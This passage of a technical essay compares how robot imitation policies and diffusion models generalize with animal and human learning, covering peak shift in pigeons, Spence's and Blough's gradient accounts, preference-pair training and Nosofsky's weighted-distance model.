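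| Blue mug | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Red bowl | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| Blue bowl | −1.25 | −0.25 |

Although the network had never seen anything blue, its output for the blue mug moved towards the handle 60% as far as its output for the red mug did, because the starting values of q₁ and q₂ made shape count for more than colour. If those values had been swapped, the output for the blue mug would have moved the same distance towards the rim.

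### When the embedding changes

The formula for Δf(x) treats the gradients as fixed, but they change with the parameters at every step. Suppose the small network trains in tiny steps on three demonstrations: the red mug by the handle, the blue bowl by the rim and the blue mug by the handle. Only shape predicts the action in all three. When the outputs reach +1, −1 and +1, the weight on colour is back at its initial 0.25, but the weight on shape has risen from 1 to 2.24. (Tiny steps keep q₁² − p₁² at 1 while p₁q₁ rises to 1, so q₁² + p₁² rises to √5.) A further correction to the red mug would now carry over to the blue mug at 80% of its strength, rather than the 60% an engineer would have predicted by computing K before training.

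The trained network's output no longer depends on colour, because p₂ has returned to zero, but its embedding still does, because q₂ is still 0.5. Someone who measured distances between embeddings would conclude that the policy distinguishes red mugs from blue ones, when it treats them identically.

If a network is extremely wide and starts from suitably scaled parameters, each parameter hardly moves during training. K then stays nearly constant, and training gives the same policy as kernel regression with K. In an ordinary network, the final output is still the starting output plus a sum of small changes, each proportional to the value of K at that step. But those values depend on the whole course of training, so the sum is much better for explaining the network's output afterwards than for predicting it.

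### Tracing a robot's actions to its demonstrations

Engineers can also use gradients to estimate which demonstrations lie behind a finished policy's actions. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training case counted slightly more. For the policies in *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), the influence of a demonstrated step (s, a) on a later action a′ in situation s′ is:

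−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ℓ is the loss on the demonstrated step, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives less weight to parameter changes that would worsen the fit to the other demonstrations. Agia and colleagues let the robot attempt its task, then total each demonstration's influence on all the actions the robot took. They add the influence on actions from successful attempts and subtract the influence on actions from failed ones, so a low total marks a demonstration that contributed to failures.

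In one experiment, a robot arm had to pull a book horizontally from a shelf, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion was more common with one background colour, so the policy could use the background as a shortcut. Tested against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. The influence scores pointed to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white. After Agia and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded 84% of the time. The influence formula is only an approximation, so the retraining is better evidence than the scores that the policy had grouped situations partly by background.

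In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) leave out H and compare only the directions of the gradients. They mixed 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations of moving a can, and selected those whose gradients best matched the gradients of ten successful examples. Successful demonstrations supplied 99.4% of the recorded steps they selected, compared with 67.8% when they selected by distance in a learned embedding. In another test, the robot had to pick up a banana, but they had demonstrations only with a peach, a mango, a snack and gum. A policy trained on the half selected by gradient succeeded 93.3% of the time, and one trained on the demonstrations selected by embedding succeeded 20% of the time.

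These results suggest that gradients are better than a general-purpose embedding at revealing what a policy can transfer between objects. The embedding came from a separate network, so the results do not show that gradients outperform the policy's own embedding. The can experiment was also slightly uneven, because the ten examples for the gradient method left out the reaching movement that successful and failed attempts shared.

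### Diffusion policies that replay their training data

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations behaves like a nearest-neighbour policy. They trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. The positions were evenly spaced over the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

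To measure copying, they compared the path of the robot's arm with all the paths in the training data:

S = 1 − d(r, 1)/d(1, 2)

Here d(r, 1) is the average distance between the robot's path and the closest training path, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that training path and the second closest. A perfect replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5. He and colleagues tested the policy in five kinds of situation:

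- The cup stood exactly where it had stood in a demonstration.
- It stood between demonstrated positions.
- Someone moved it slowly through the empty square.
- Someone moved it out of the fixed camera's view.
- It stayed in a demonstrated position while the scene changed, through unfamiliar objects such as a hammer, new shadows, or a picture of a cat or a dog in place of the fixed camera's image.

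In every condition, the policy almost exactly replayed one of its training paths. With the cup between demonstrated positions, it followed the path for one of the neighbouring positions instead of a path in between. When the images were very unfamiliar, it fell back on one or two particular paths, even for the cat and the dog. The score measures only copying. He and colleagues do not claim that the policy chose the right path to copy, and in two of the seven altered scenes it chose the wrong one.

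In this experiment, each demonstrated action applies at full strength throughout some region of situations and gives way abruptly to another at the border, whereas the pigeons' pecking faded with distance. This behaviour fits the training method, since the diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on a finite dataset produces only actions from that dataset. A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and is trained on 50 to 200 demonstrations, so it can come close to that minimum. It may even need to, because when He and colleagues stopped training at the point where the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest, the policy could not reproduce the paths it had trained on.

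They then built an explicit lookup table. An image network learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same recorded moment and different embeddings to different moments. At run time, the robot finds the stored moment whose embedding is most similar to the current one and follows the path recorded there, or raises an alarm if none is similar enough. When the cup was in a demonstrated position, the lookup table and the diffusion policy both completed every grasp. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes.

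A cruder lookup table that compared raw pixels completed only 63.3% of the grasps. Lookup therefore worked well only with a suitable similarity measure, which the better table got from training. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) cites the success of lookup as a reason to keep the demonstrations in the robot at run time, where engineers can inspect and revise them.

### More data and longer training

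He et al. caution that they used only small datasets, and that diffusion policies may begin to generalize over actions as datasets grow. They illustrate this with a large network trained on points from a star-shaped curve. The network reproduced little beyond the training points when it had 20 of them, but recovered the whole star when it had 100,000.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how dataset size affects imitation on an artificial task. Each observation was a list of 16 numbers, of which only the first mattered. The correct action lay in one of four ranges, whose positions shifted with that number. With 1,000 observations and one action for each, the policy mostly reproduced the stored action when given a training observation again. With 100,000, it hardly ever did, yet it matched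 the demonstrator's range of actions far better, which it could only have done by combining information from different observations. Even the policy trained on 1,000 examples reproduced stored actions less often as new observations moved further from the training ones, so replay in unfamiliar situations may be less general than the cup experiment suggests.

How long an engineer trains a policy also affects how closely it sticks to its stored cases. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated threading task and compared their actions on 600 others. At first the policies' actions grew more alike, as they should if both were learning the task. Later they diverged, and each policy's actions moved closer to those in its own training set. In similar experiments, the average success rate kept rising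 for a while after this divergence began, but the policies lost their occasional successes from difficult starting positions. Sun and colleagues describe the lookup account as a static view of something that changes during training.

Policies other than diffusion policies can also switch sharply between actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, with networks that predict one action, on 28 benchmarks. Both kinds switched sharply between actions when the observation changed slightly. When a robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go round either side equally well, every action sampled from the flow policy went the same way. Pan and colleagues attributed this to sparse data, because two demonstrations rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same situation.

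Larger models can also repeat a familiar action when they should not. Vision-language-action models choose a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the models still almost always went for the original object. Their similarity measure depended almost entirely on the scene.

### Simple rules instead of stored cases

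A rival account holds that large networks generalize well because they prefer simple rules that fit the data, and that distance to stored cases is the wrong place to look. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, compares a large network to a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. Such a polynomial can fit almost anything, but if the data lie on a straight line, it will settle on the line. Wilson supports this with a bound on the error rate R for new cases from the same source as the training data:

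R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n)

In this formula, R̂ is the error rate on the n training cases, and K is now the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the learned rule, given the network's architecture. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a rule fits 10,000 cases perfectly and δ is 0.05, the bound is 6% for a 100-bit rule and 19% for a 1,000-bit rule. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalize well if the rule it has learned is simple. But like the guarantee for cloning, the bound does not extend to a different kitchen.

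Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that no learner can do better than chance without a bias that comes from outside the data, and that the best general-purpose bias is towards short programs. The ideal version, Solomonoff induction, considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it exactly, but they argue that the leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

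One of their examples shows how the two accounts can disagree. A function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and must guess what it returns for 0. The simple rule "return the input" gives 0. A nearest-neighbour learner would answer 4, because 4 is the closest input it has seen. A kernel average of the stored outputs must lie between 4 and 11.

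But the second version of kernel regression, a sum with fitted coefficients, does give 0 if the kernel is the product of the two inputs, k(x, x′) = xx′, so a kernel can contain a preference for a simple rule. Wilson makes a related point with a Gaussian process, a kernel method that can perfectly fit images with deliberately wrong labels and still generalize reasonably well, just as a deep network can. Showing that a network behaves like some kernel method does not refute the simplicity account. The two accounts differ only when the lookup account is restricted to a particular kernel, such as one that fades with distance.

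Goodman's objection to "similar" also applies to "simple". The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity. They respond by measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. By that measure, "reach for the handle" may be a short rule for a network trained on millions of kitchen pictures and a long one for an untrained network.

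To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter needs situations where the closest demonstration and the simplest rule lead to different actions. The cup experiment comes close to providing one. A policy that had learned the simple rule "move the gripper to the cup" would have followed new paths when the cup stood between demonstrated positions. The policy replayed old paths instead, which favours the lookup account for policies trained on 30 demonstrations. The results with 100,000 artificial examples fit both accounts, because the policy may have learned the rule behind the demonstrations, or may have learned to ignore the 15 irrelevant numbers and then blended many nearby examples.

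Tests well outside the range of the demonstrations would distinguish those two possibilities. A policy that blends neighbours would keep repeating the actions from the edge of the range, while one that had learned the rule would continue to follow the cup. The cup must stay visible in these tests. When He and colleagues moved it beyond the demonstrated positions, it also left the fixed camera's view, so even a policy that knew the rule might have been unable to apply it.

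Another test would be to retrain the policy with a demonstration removed. If the policy depends on its nearest stored case, removing that case should noticeably change its action, but if it has learned a rule that hundreds of demonstrations support, removing any one of them should make little difference.

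## Peak shift: how counterexamples move the strongest response

A trainer can also show a learner where not to respond. In an experiment published in 1959, Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres (nm), the rewarded stimulus (S+), but not for pecking at it when it was lit at a second wavelength, the unrewarded stimulus (S−). S− was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group, and a control group was trained on 550 nm alone. Hanson then tested the birds on a range of wavelengths.

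The control birds pecked most at 550 nm. The birds with S− at 560 nm clearly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, although they had never earned food at 540 nm, and their pecking fell sharply by 530 nm. In this effect, called peak shift, training on S+ and S− moves the strongest response from S+ to a stimulus on the side away from S−. The shift was larger when S− was closer to S+, and the shifted peaks were higher than the control birds' peak.

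Peak shift is reliable in pigeons. Weiss and Weissman (1992), in *GENERALIZATION PEAK SHIFT FOR AUTOSHAPED AND OPERANT KEY PECKS*, trained birds to distinguish 528 nm from 540 nm, and every bird later pecked most at a wavelength beyond S+. Some of the birds had received food with one colour whether or not they pecked. Their peak rates were 33% to 80% higher than their rates at the training stimuli, so peak shift does not require pecking to earn the food.

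### Subtracting one gradient from another

Spence had published an explanation in 1937, two decades before Hanson's experiment. On this account, reward creates a gradient of excitation centred on S+, and non-reward creates a gradient of inhibition centred on S−. The strength of the response to any stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition at that point on the gradients.

Suppose both gradients are Gaussian with a width of 15 nm, and that their heights are 1 for excitation and 0.6 for inhibition. The net response at wavelength x is then:

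r(x) = e^(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.6e^(−(x − 560)²/450)

The 450 is twice the square of the width. The last column of the table replaces both Gaussians with exponentials, e^(−d/15), of the same heights. All figures are rounded after the subtraction.

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response | Net response with exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
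| 550 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 545 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 520 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Moving from 550 to 545 nm reduces excitation by only 0.05, because a Gaussian is nearly flat at its top, but it reduces inhibition by 0.12. Further out, little inhibition is left to remove, so the response falls along with the excitation. The exact peak is at 544 nm. It would be at 540 nm if the excitation and inhibition curves had equal heights.

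Subtraction explains the peak's location better than its height. Subtracting inhibition from excitation can never produce a response stronger than the peak from S+ training alone, yet Hanson's shifted peaks were higher than the control group's. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* also found that simply adding the two gradients only partly accounted for how ants responded to odours after learning to tell two of them apart.

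### Why the top has to be round

With exponential gradients, the net response in the table is highest at 550 nm, so there is no peak shift. This holds for any two exponentials of equal width k. At a distance t beyond S+, with S− a distance D away on the other side and inhibition of height h, the net response is:

e^(−t/k) − he^(−(t + D)/k) = e^(−t/k)(1 − he^(−D/k))

The bracket does not depend on t, so inhibition removes the same fraction of the response everywhere on the far side of S+, and the peak stays where it was. A narrower inhibitory gradient could move the peak, but with the heights and spacing used here, that would require k for the excitatory gradient to be above 45 nm, three times the value in the table.

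Noise in perception may explain this apparent conflict with Shepard's law. Shepard argued in reply to Nosofsky that such noise hides the exponential when stimuli are easily confused. Here it would round off the top of the gradient, and wavelengths 10 nm apart may well be close enough for this to matter.

The underlying gradient may not be exponential, though. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to birds. They distinguished dimensions of intensity, such as loudness, from dimensions along which a change rearranges the pattern of activity in the sense organs, such as wavelength, and concluded that Gaussians describe gradients of the second kind better than exponentials do. Observing peak shift cannot distinguish a true Gaussian from a blurred exponential, since both have the rounded top that peak shift requires.

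### Learning from errors

In 1975 Blough offered an account in which the two gradients come out of a single learning rule. As Livesey and McLaren (2017) describe it in *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension*, each stimulus activates many small elements in a Gaussian pattern, and similar stimuli activate overlapping sets. The response r(s) to stimulus s is the sum of the elements' weights, each multiplied by that element's activation. In a simple version of the model, each trial changes the weight of element j by:

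Δwⱼ = η(λ − r(s))aⱼ(s)

Here aⱼ(s) is the element's activation, η is the step size, and λ is 1 if food comes and 0 otherwise. This is gradient descent on a one-layer network. Its kernel K(s, s′) is the overlap between the elements that stimuli s and s′ activate.

Suppose training continues until the response is exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−. If K is scaled so that every stimulus has an overlap of 1 with itself, and ρ is the overlap between S+ and S−, the response to any stimulus x is:

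r(x) = [K(x, S+) − ρK(x, S−)] / (1 − ρ²)

This is Spence's subtraction again, but learning now sets the height of the inhibition at ρ and scales up the whole curve. If K is a Gaussian 15 nm wide, ρ is 0.80 for Hanson's pair. The response is 1 at 550 nm, 1.31 at 540 nm and 0.84 at 530 nm, with a peak of 1.33 at 542 nm. Error correction therefore produces a response stronger than the reward level that training on S+ alone would teach, as Hanson found.

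Blough's error-correction account also correctly predicts a larger shift when S− is closer to S+. With S− at 555, 560 and 570 nm, it puts the peak at about 539, 542 and 547 nm. Spence's subtraction with a fixed inhibitory height of 0.6 puts the peak at about 545, 544 and 546 nm, with no steady trend. With an exponential kernel, error correction leaves responses on the far side of S+ exactly as they would have been without S−, so Blough's account also needs a kernel with a rounded peak to produce the shift.

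Hinson and Higa (1989), in *Stimulus variation and dimensional contrast*, rewarded four pigeons equally for pecking at any of 12 wavelengths from 596 to 618 nm, and never for pecking at four shorter ones. The birds usually pecked most between 606 and 610 nm, and 10% to 25% less at 618 nm. Of the theories they considered, only Blough's predicts this extra responding on the side of the rewarded range nearer the unrewarded wavelengths.

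But moving the unrewarded wavelengths further away did not move the peak, even though the birds found the border much easier to detect. Blough's model seems to imply that the peak should have moved. With three other birds, widening the range of rewarded wavelengths did move the peak, from 600 to 608 nm. The position of the good examples may therefore matter as much as that of the bad ones.

The learning rule also affects how to use bad examples, because a learner that does not respond to S− makes no error and so learns nothing from it. In errorless learning, a trainer introduces S− so gradually that the animal hardly ever responds to it, and peak shift usually does not appear. Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduced this effect with a simple neural network in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*.

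### People who can state the rule

People who learn to tell two simple stimuli apart usually show no such peak. Like most people in the experiment with fictitious minerals, they respond as if they had learned a rule, so their accuracy is highest at the ends of the range. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, suspected that the use of such rules masked a gradient like the pigeons', so they made the difference between the stimuli hard to put into words.

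Thirty-two people were trained to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green. Each colour was S+ for its own key and S− for the other, so the peak could shift in both directions. Unrelated patterns appeared between the colours to make comparison difficult, and by the end of training people were right only 67% of the time. The participants then saw 15 hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue, six times each and without feedback.

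In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the trained hues and significantly lower six steps beyond them, at the ends of the range. By the last third, the drop at the ends had disappeared. Livesey and McLaren propose that people began by responding to similarity, then learned from seeing the whole range that the colours ran from yellow to blue.

A second experiment tested this with a narrower range of colours. The analysis excluded 28 of the 102 students because they had barely learned the task. After the test, the others described how the two training colours had differed. The 42 who described the difference correctly had produced a rising curve from the start. The other 32 showed peak shift in the first third of the test, and their curve then changed to a rising one. Since they had no feedback, they must have used something from training to work out which key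 went with which end of the colour range. They may have noticed that they tended to press left for bluer squares.

The link with stating the rule is a correlation, and the people who could state it had also done better in training. Other experiments varied people's opportunity to find a rule. Livesey and McLaren describe one by Jones and McLaren, in which people learned to sort two brightnesses of green. After full training, people stated the rule and their accuracy rose towards the extremes. When Jones and McLaren halved the training or made the feedback less reliable, people mostly failed to find the rule and showed peak shift.

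Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, let students learn a rule and then made it less useful for one group. The students sorted pictures of nine circles into two categories. Colour and size both separated the categories, and the students were told which feature to attend to. That feature distinguished the categories on every test trial for one group, but on only half of the trials for the other.

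The analysis included 184 people. In the first group, accuracy rose towards the extremes, even on pictures that people rated as untypical of the category. In the second group, it rose just beyond the trained values and then fell. The fall narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance, so the evidence for a true peak is weak. In an unplanned analysis, Lee and Livesey found a peak-shifted curve on trials that came right after a trial where the rule did not apply, and a rising curve on trials that came right after one where it did. If that holds up, the same person can switch between rule and similarity from one trial to the next.

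Peak shift also appears in people when no simple rule is available. Wills and Mackintosh built a series of patterns from abstract icons, with neighbouring patterns sharing many icons, and both pigeons and people showed peak shift along it. But Livesey and McLaren report that the shift disappeared in pigeons when each icon kept a fixed position instead of moving from trial to trial. The proportion of shared icons was the same in both conditions, so counting shared features cannot explain the difference, and the birds' similarity measure must have taken account of the layout.

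### What happens far from the training stimuli

These experiments suggest testing an imitating agent by training it on S+ and S−, then presenting stimuli far beyond S+. If the agent generalizes by similarity, its response should peak and then fall, because distant stimuli resemble neither training case. If it has learned a rule, its response should stay high or keep rising. A policy that replays its demonstrations, as the diffusion policies did with their 30, might instead give the same response throughout a region and then switch abruptly.

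A response that falls is good evidence against a simple rule that covers the whole range. A response that keeps rising is harder to interpret. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist represent each stimulus by the activity it causes in a set of receptor cells. They measure how two stimuli are related by their overlap, s·s′ = Σᵢ sᵢs′ᵢ, and rank responses by the overlap with S+ minus the overlap with S−. Now take the straight line through the two training stimuli, with position x = 0 at S− and x = 1 at S+. Along it, the difference in overlap is:

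‖s₊ − s₋‖²x + constant

The response rises for as long as x does, so it has no peak, even though the learner has no rule and only compares patterns of activity. Raising the volume of a sound makes the same receptors more active, which moves the pattern roughly along a straight line. In one experiment, some rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and others learned the reverse. In both groups, responses rose in the direction from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one. Changing the wavelength of a light makes some receptors more active and others less active, so the pattern follows a curved path on which the response can fall again.

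Overlap is the kernel that let a weighted sum of stored cases keep following the rule "return the input" beyond its data. An experimenter who wants to distinguish generalization by similarity from generalization by rule should therefore vary a dimension like hue or orientation, and keep brightness, size and loudness constant.

Even that may not be enough. In *Modelling Dual-Processes in a Connectionist Network*, Johnson and McLaren (2022) trained a network with ten input units, ten hidden units and two outputs on two neighbouring hues, each of which activated the inputs in a Gaussian pattern. The network showed peak shift. But when they raised only the parameter that stands for attention, from 0.2 to 12, and left what the network had learned unchanged, its accuracy no longer fell at the extremes.

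The parameter multiplies the input to each unit, and the unit's activity levels off as its input grows. At the low setting, a unit that receives a tenth of the largest input is 12% as active as the most active unit. At the high setting, it is 59% as active, so distant hues activate many of the units that matter for the trained hues, and the network generalizes much more broadly. Johnson and McLaren have shown that a network can produce both curves without a verbal rule. They set the parameter by hand rather than fitting it to the human data, so they have not shown that attention changes in this way in people.

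In Lee and Livesey's ratings, people did not call the extreme pictures typical. They should have if their accuracy had stayed high at the extremes because everything looked alike to them. The equivalent check for a network is to measure K between the extreme cases and the training cases. A strong response where K is close to zero would be hard to explain by similarity.

### Bad demonstrations and preference pairs

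Small neural networks show peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, trained multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks of a few layers, on tasks from earlier animal experiments. The networks reproduced the animals' gradients, including peak shift and the effects of intensity. For large robot policies and language models, peak shift is a mathematical prediction, and how well it holds depends on their kernels.

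Even ordinary behaviour cloning involves counterexamples, because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the others. Suppose a robot learns to take 9-cm-wide cups by the handle and 10-cm-wide cups by the rim. It may then prefer the handle most strongly for 8-cm cups. This would usually do little harm, since the robot would still take a 9-cm cup by the handle.

The consequences are more serious when the action itself varies, because the agent then tends to choose the action at the peak. Suppose an engineer also trains the robot to make the actions in bad demonstrations less probable. If the engineer marks a grip of 5 newtons as good for an egg and 6 newtons as bad because it cracks the shell, the robot's most probable grip may shift to 4 newtons, and the robot may drop the egg.

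Language models learn from similar contrasts. In a preference pair, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train on such pairs, uses the loss:

L = −log p, where p = σ(β[m(y⁺) − m(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, m(y) is how much the log-probability of answer y has risen since this training began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. One small training step with step size η changes the log-probability of any third answer y by about:

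ηβ(1 − p)[K(y, y⁺) − K(y, y⁻)]

This is Spence's subtraction with gradients of equal height. If K has a round top, the answer that gains most from the step may be one that no rater has seen, lying beyond the preferred answer. In the pigeon example, equal heights moved the peak by 10 nm, the distance between S+ and S−. The factor 1 − p shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer, so, as in errorless learning, the model learns little from a pair it already gets right.

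Suppose raters compare answers of 150 and 200 words and always prefer the shorter. A model that generalizes by similarity might come to favour answers of about 120 words but gain no preference for ten-word answers. It would need some correction near the examples. A model that learned "shorter is better" would prefer the shorter of any two answers, however short, so it could fail badly far from the examples. The answers a model actually gives would also depend on how likely each length was before training, and we shouldn't expect a language model's kernel to be a neat Gaussian.

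If peak shift does occur, bad examples on both sides of the good one should prevent it. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning to stimuli separated in time from their outcomes, used this design and predicted no shift because the two inhibitory gradients should cancel. It cites a human experiment by Ng and colleagues that found none. In the answer-length example, this design would mean that raters also reject 100-word answers in favour of 150-word ones.

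An experiment could check all this in a large model. An engineer would choose a dimension that can be varied without changing intensity, such as the hue of an object for a robot policy, and place S+ and S− near the middle of a wide range. Separate copies of the model would train on:

- S+ alone, as in Hanson's control group
- S+ with S− on one side, at several distances
- S+ with S− on the other side, to rule out a bias that the model had before training
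- S+ with an S− on each side.

The engineer would then freeze each copy and test it across the whole range, with several random seeds. The test should measure how much the log-odds of the trained action have changed since the start of training, because probabilities close to 1 would hide a peak. The same design would work for preference pairs whose answers differ along one measurable dimension, with the control copy trained only on the preferred answers.

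If the model generalizes by similarity with a rounded gradient, the peak should move away from S−, move further when S− is closer, and return to S+ when there is an S− on each side. With a sharply pointed gradient, such as an exponential, the peak should stay at S+ in all these cases. If the model has learned a rule from the one-sided contrast, the response should keep rising to the end of the range, even where K with the training cases is close to zero.

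## Which dimensions count, and how training sets their weights

The peak-shift experiments mostly varied one dimension at a time, but a mug and a bowl can differ in colour, shape and size at once. To predict what a robot will do with a new object, we need a rule for combining those differences and a weight for each dimension, and training can change the weights.

### Separable and integral dimensions

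People can judge the size of a circle while ignoring the tilt of a line drawn across it, so psychologists call size and tilt separable dimensions. The brightness and saturation of a colour are integral dimensions, because people see one overall difference between two colours and struggle to judge either dimension alone. Separability is partly learned. Young children group objects by overall similarity where adults would use colour or size alone, and practice at sorting can make a dimension more separable.

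If two stimuli differ by d₁ along one dimension and d₂ along another, one formula covers the usual ways of measuring the distance between them:

d = (d₁ʳ + d₂ʳ)^(1/r)

With r = 1, the distance is the sum of the differences. This is called the city-block distance, after walking along a grid of streets, and it usually suits separable dimensions. With r = 2, the distance is the straight-line or Euclidean distance, which usually suits integral dimensions. Differences of 3 and 4 give a city-block distance of 7 and a Euclidean distance of 5. Rotating the axes can change the city-block distance but not the Euclidean distance, so the city-block distance depends on which directions count as dimensions.

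In *Integrality/Separability of Stimulus Dimensions and Multidimensional Generalization in Pigeons*, Soto and Wasserman (2010) tested whether pigeons follow the same pattern. Four birds saw circles of six sizes, each crossed by a line at one of six tilts. Another four saw pictures of an aeroplane turned to six angles about each of two axes. In each set of 36 pictures, only one brought food. Soto and Wasserman assumed Shepard's exponential gradient and converted the pecking at each picture into a distance from the rewarded one. They then looked for the value of r that best predicted the effect of changing both dimensions from the effects of changing each alone.

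If a change in size halves the pecking, and so does a change in tilt, both changes together should leave 25% of the pecking under the city-block rule (r = 1) and 38% under the Euclidean rule (r = 2). The best-fitting r was 0.64 for the circles, which would leave 13%, and 1.72 for the aeroplane, which would leave 35%. A second aeroplane experiment, in which four birds chose between two pictures, gave an r of 2.14. The city-block rule fitted better for all four circle birds, and the Euclidean rule fitted better for all but one of the aeroplane birds. One pigeon was tested with both circles and aeroplanes, and its r rose from 0.61 to 4.24.

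A value of r below 1 does not give a true metric, because a detour through a third stimulus can be shorter than the direct route. Soto and Wasserman suggest that their task may have exaggerated the effect, since the birds gained nothing by pecking at any picture but one. The values also depend on the assumed shape of the gradient. If it is Gaussian, the logarithm of the response gives the square of the distance, and every r doubles, to 1.28 for the circles and to 3.44 and 4.28 for the aeroplane. The experiments show that dimensions combine differently in the two kinds of stimuli, but they do not establish the exact metric for either.

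Colour and shape are separable for adults, but a neural network may not represent them separately. Training it to respond to shape would then also change how it responds to colour.

### Weighted distance and the blue mug

In 1986 Nosofsky published a model of categorization that gives each dimension its own weight. For separable dimensions, it has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the new case x and each stored example y: d(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ|xₖ − yₖ|, where wₖ is the weight of dimension k.
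2. Turn each distance into a similarity: s(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y)).
3. Add up the similarities to the examples of each category. The probability of choosing a category is its total divided by the total for all categories.

When the model is applied to the kitchen robot, the two grasps are the categories, and the red mug and blue bowl are the stored examples. Any difference in colour or in shape counts as 1 before weighting, and the weights are 0.5 for colour and 2 for shape. The blue mug differs from the red mug only in colour, so their distance is 0.5 and their similarity is 0.607. It differs from the blue bowl only in shape, so their distance is 2 and their similarity is 0.135. The probability of the handle grasp is therefore 0.607/(0.607 + 0.135) = 0.82, and swapping the two weights lowers it to 0.18.

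With one example of each grasp, the probability of the handle grasp depends only on the weight of shape minus the weight of colour, so equal weights give 0.5 whatever their size. If the demonstrator lifts the blue bowl three times instead of once, the bowl's total rises to 0.406 and the probability of the handle grasp falls from 0.82 to 0.60, even though the weights stay the same. Kernel regression would use the same proportions to blend the two grasps, but Nosofsky's model treats them as probabilities, so the robot makes one grasp or the other.

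In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky tested the model with 16 stimuli that varied along separable dimensions. People first learned to identify each stimulus, and Nosofsky used their confusions to map the stimuli. The same map accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorization tasks, as long as the weights could differ between tasks. A person's sense of which stimuli are alike can therefore change with the task even if the underlying map stays the same. But Nosofsky's model does not explain how people come to have these weights.

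### Learning that a dimension matters

Lawrence found in 1949 that animals can carry a dimension's weight from one task to another. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) describes how some of his rats learned to choose between black and white, and others between rough and smooth. All the rats then faced a new problem, such as going left when the shapes were black and right when they were white. The rats trained earlier on black and white learned it better. Simply approaching the previously rewarded colour would not have helped them, because the new problem required a different response. Lawrence called this effect acquired distinctiveness.

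Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, found in one experiment that people who had learned to sort squares by size or by brightness were better at detecting differences along that dimension than people who had sorted by the other dimension or not at all. The 16 squares combined four sizes with four levels of brightness, and the border between categories lay between the second and third levels. After any sorting training, participants judged whether two squares were exactly the same.

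The improvement was largest at the border between the categories. A single weight for brightness cannot explain this, because it would stretch the whole brightness scale evenly. Training must also have changed distances within the dimension.

Training made people worse at telling squares apart much less often than it made them better. Across four experiments, Goldstone found only one case of this worsening, called acquired equivalence, and it occurred with separable dimensions but not integral ones. Other researchers have found mostly acquired equivalence with complex drawings that resemble biological cells, so the balance between the two effects seems to depend on the material.

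The four-parameter network that learned to grasp mugs and bowls also shows acquired distinctiveness. Suppose an engineer trains it on its three demonstrations, then replaces its second layer with one that starts at zero and teaches it which arm to use. Early learning in the new layer depends only on q₁² and q₂², where q₁ scales shape in the embedding and q₂ scales colour. The first task raised q₁² from 1 to 1.62 and left q₂² at 0.25, so the network starts learning 1.62 times as fast as it would have without that task if shape decides which arm to use, and no faster or slower if colour does.

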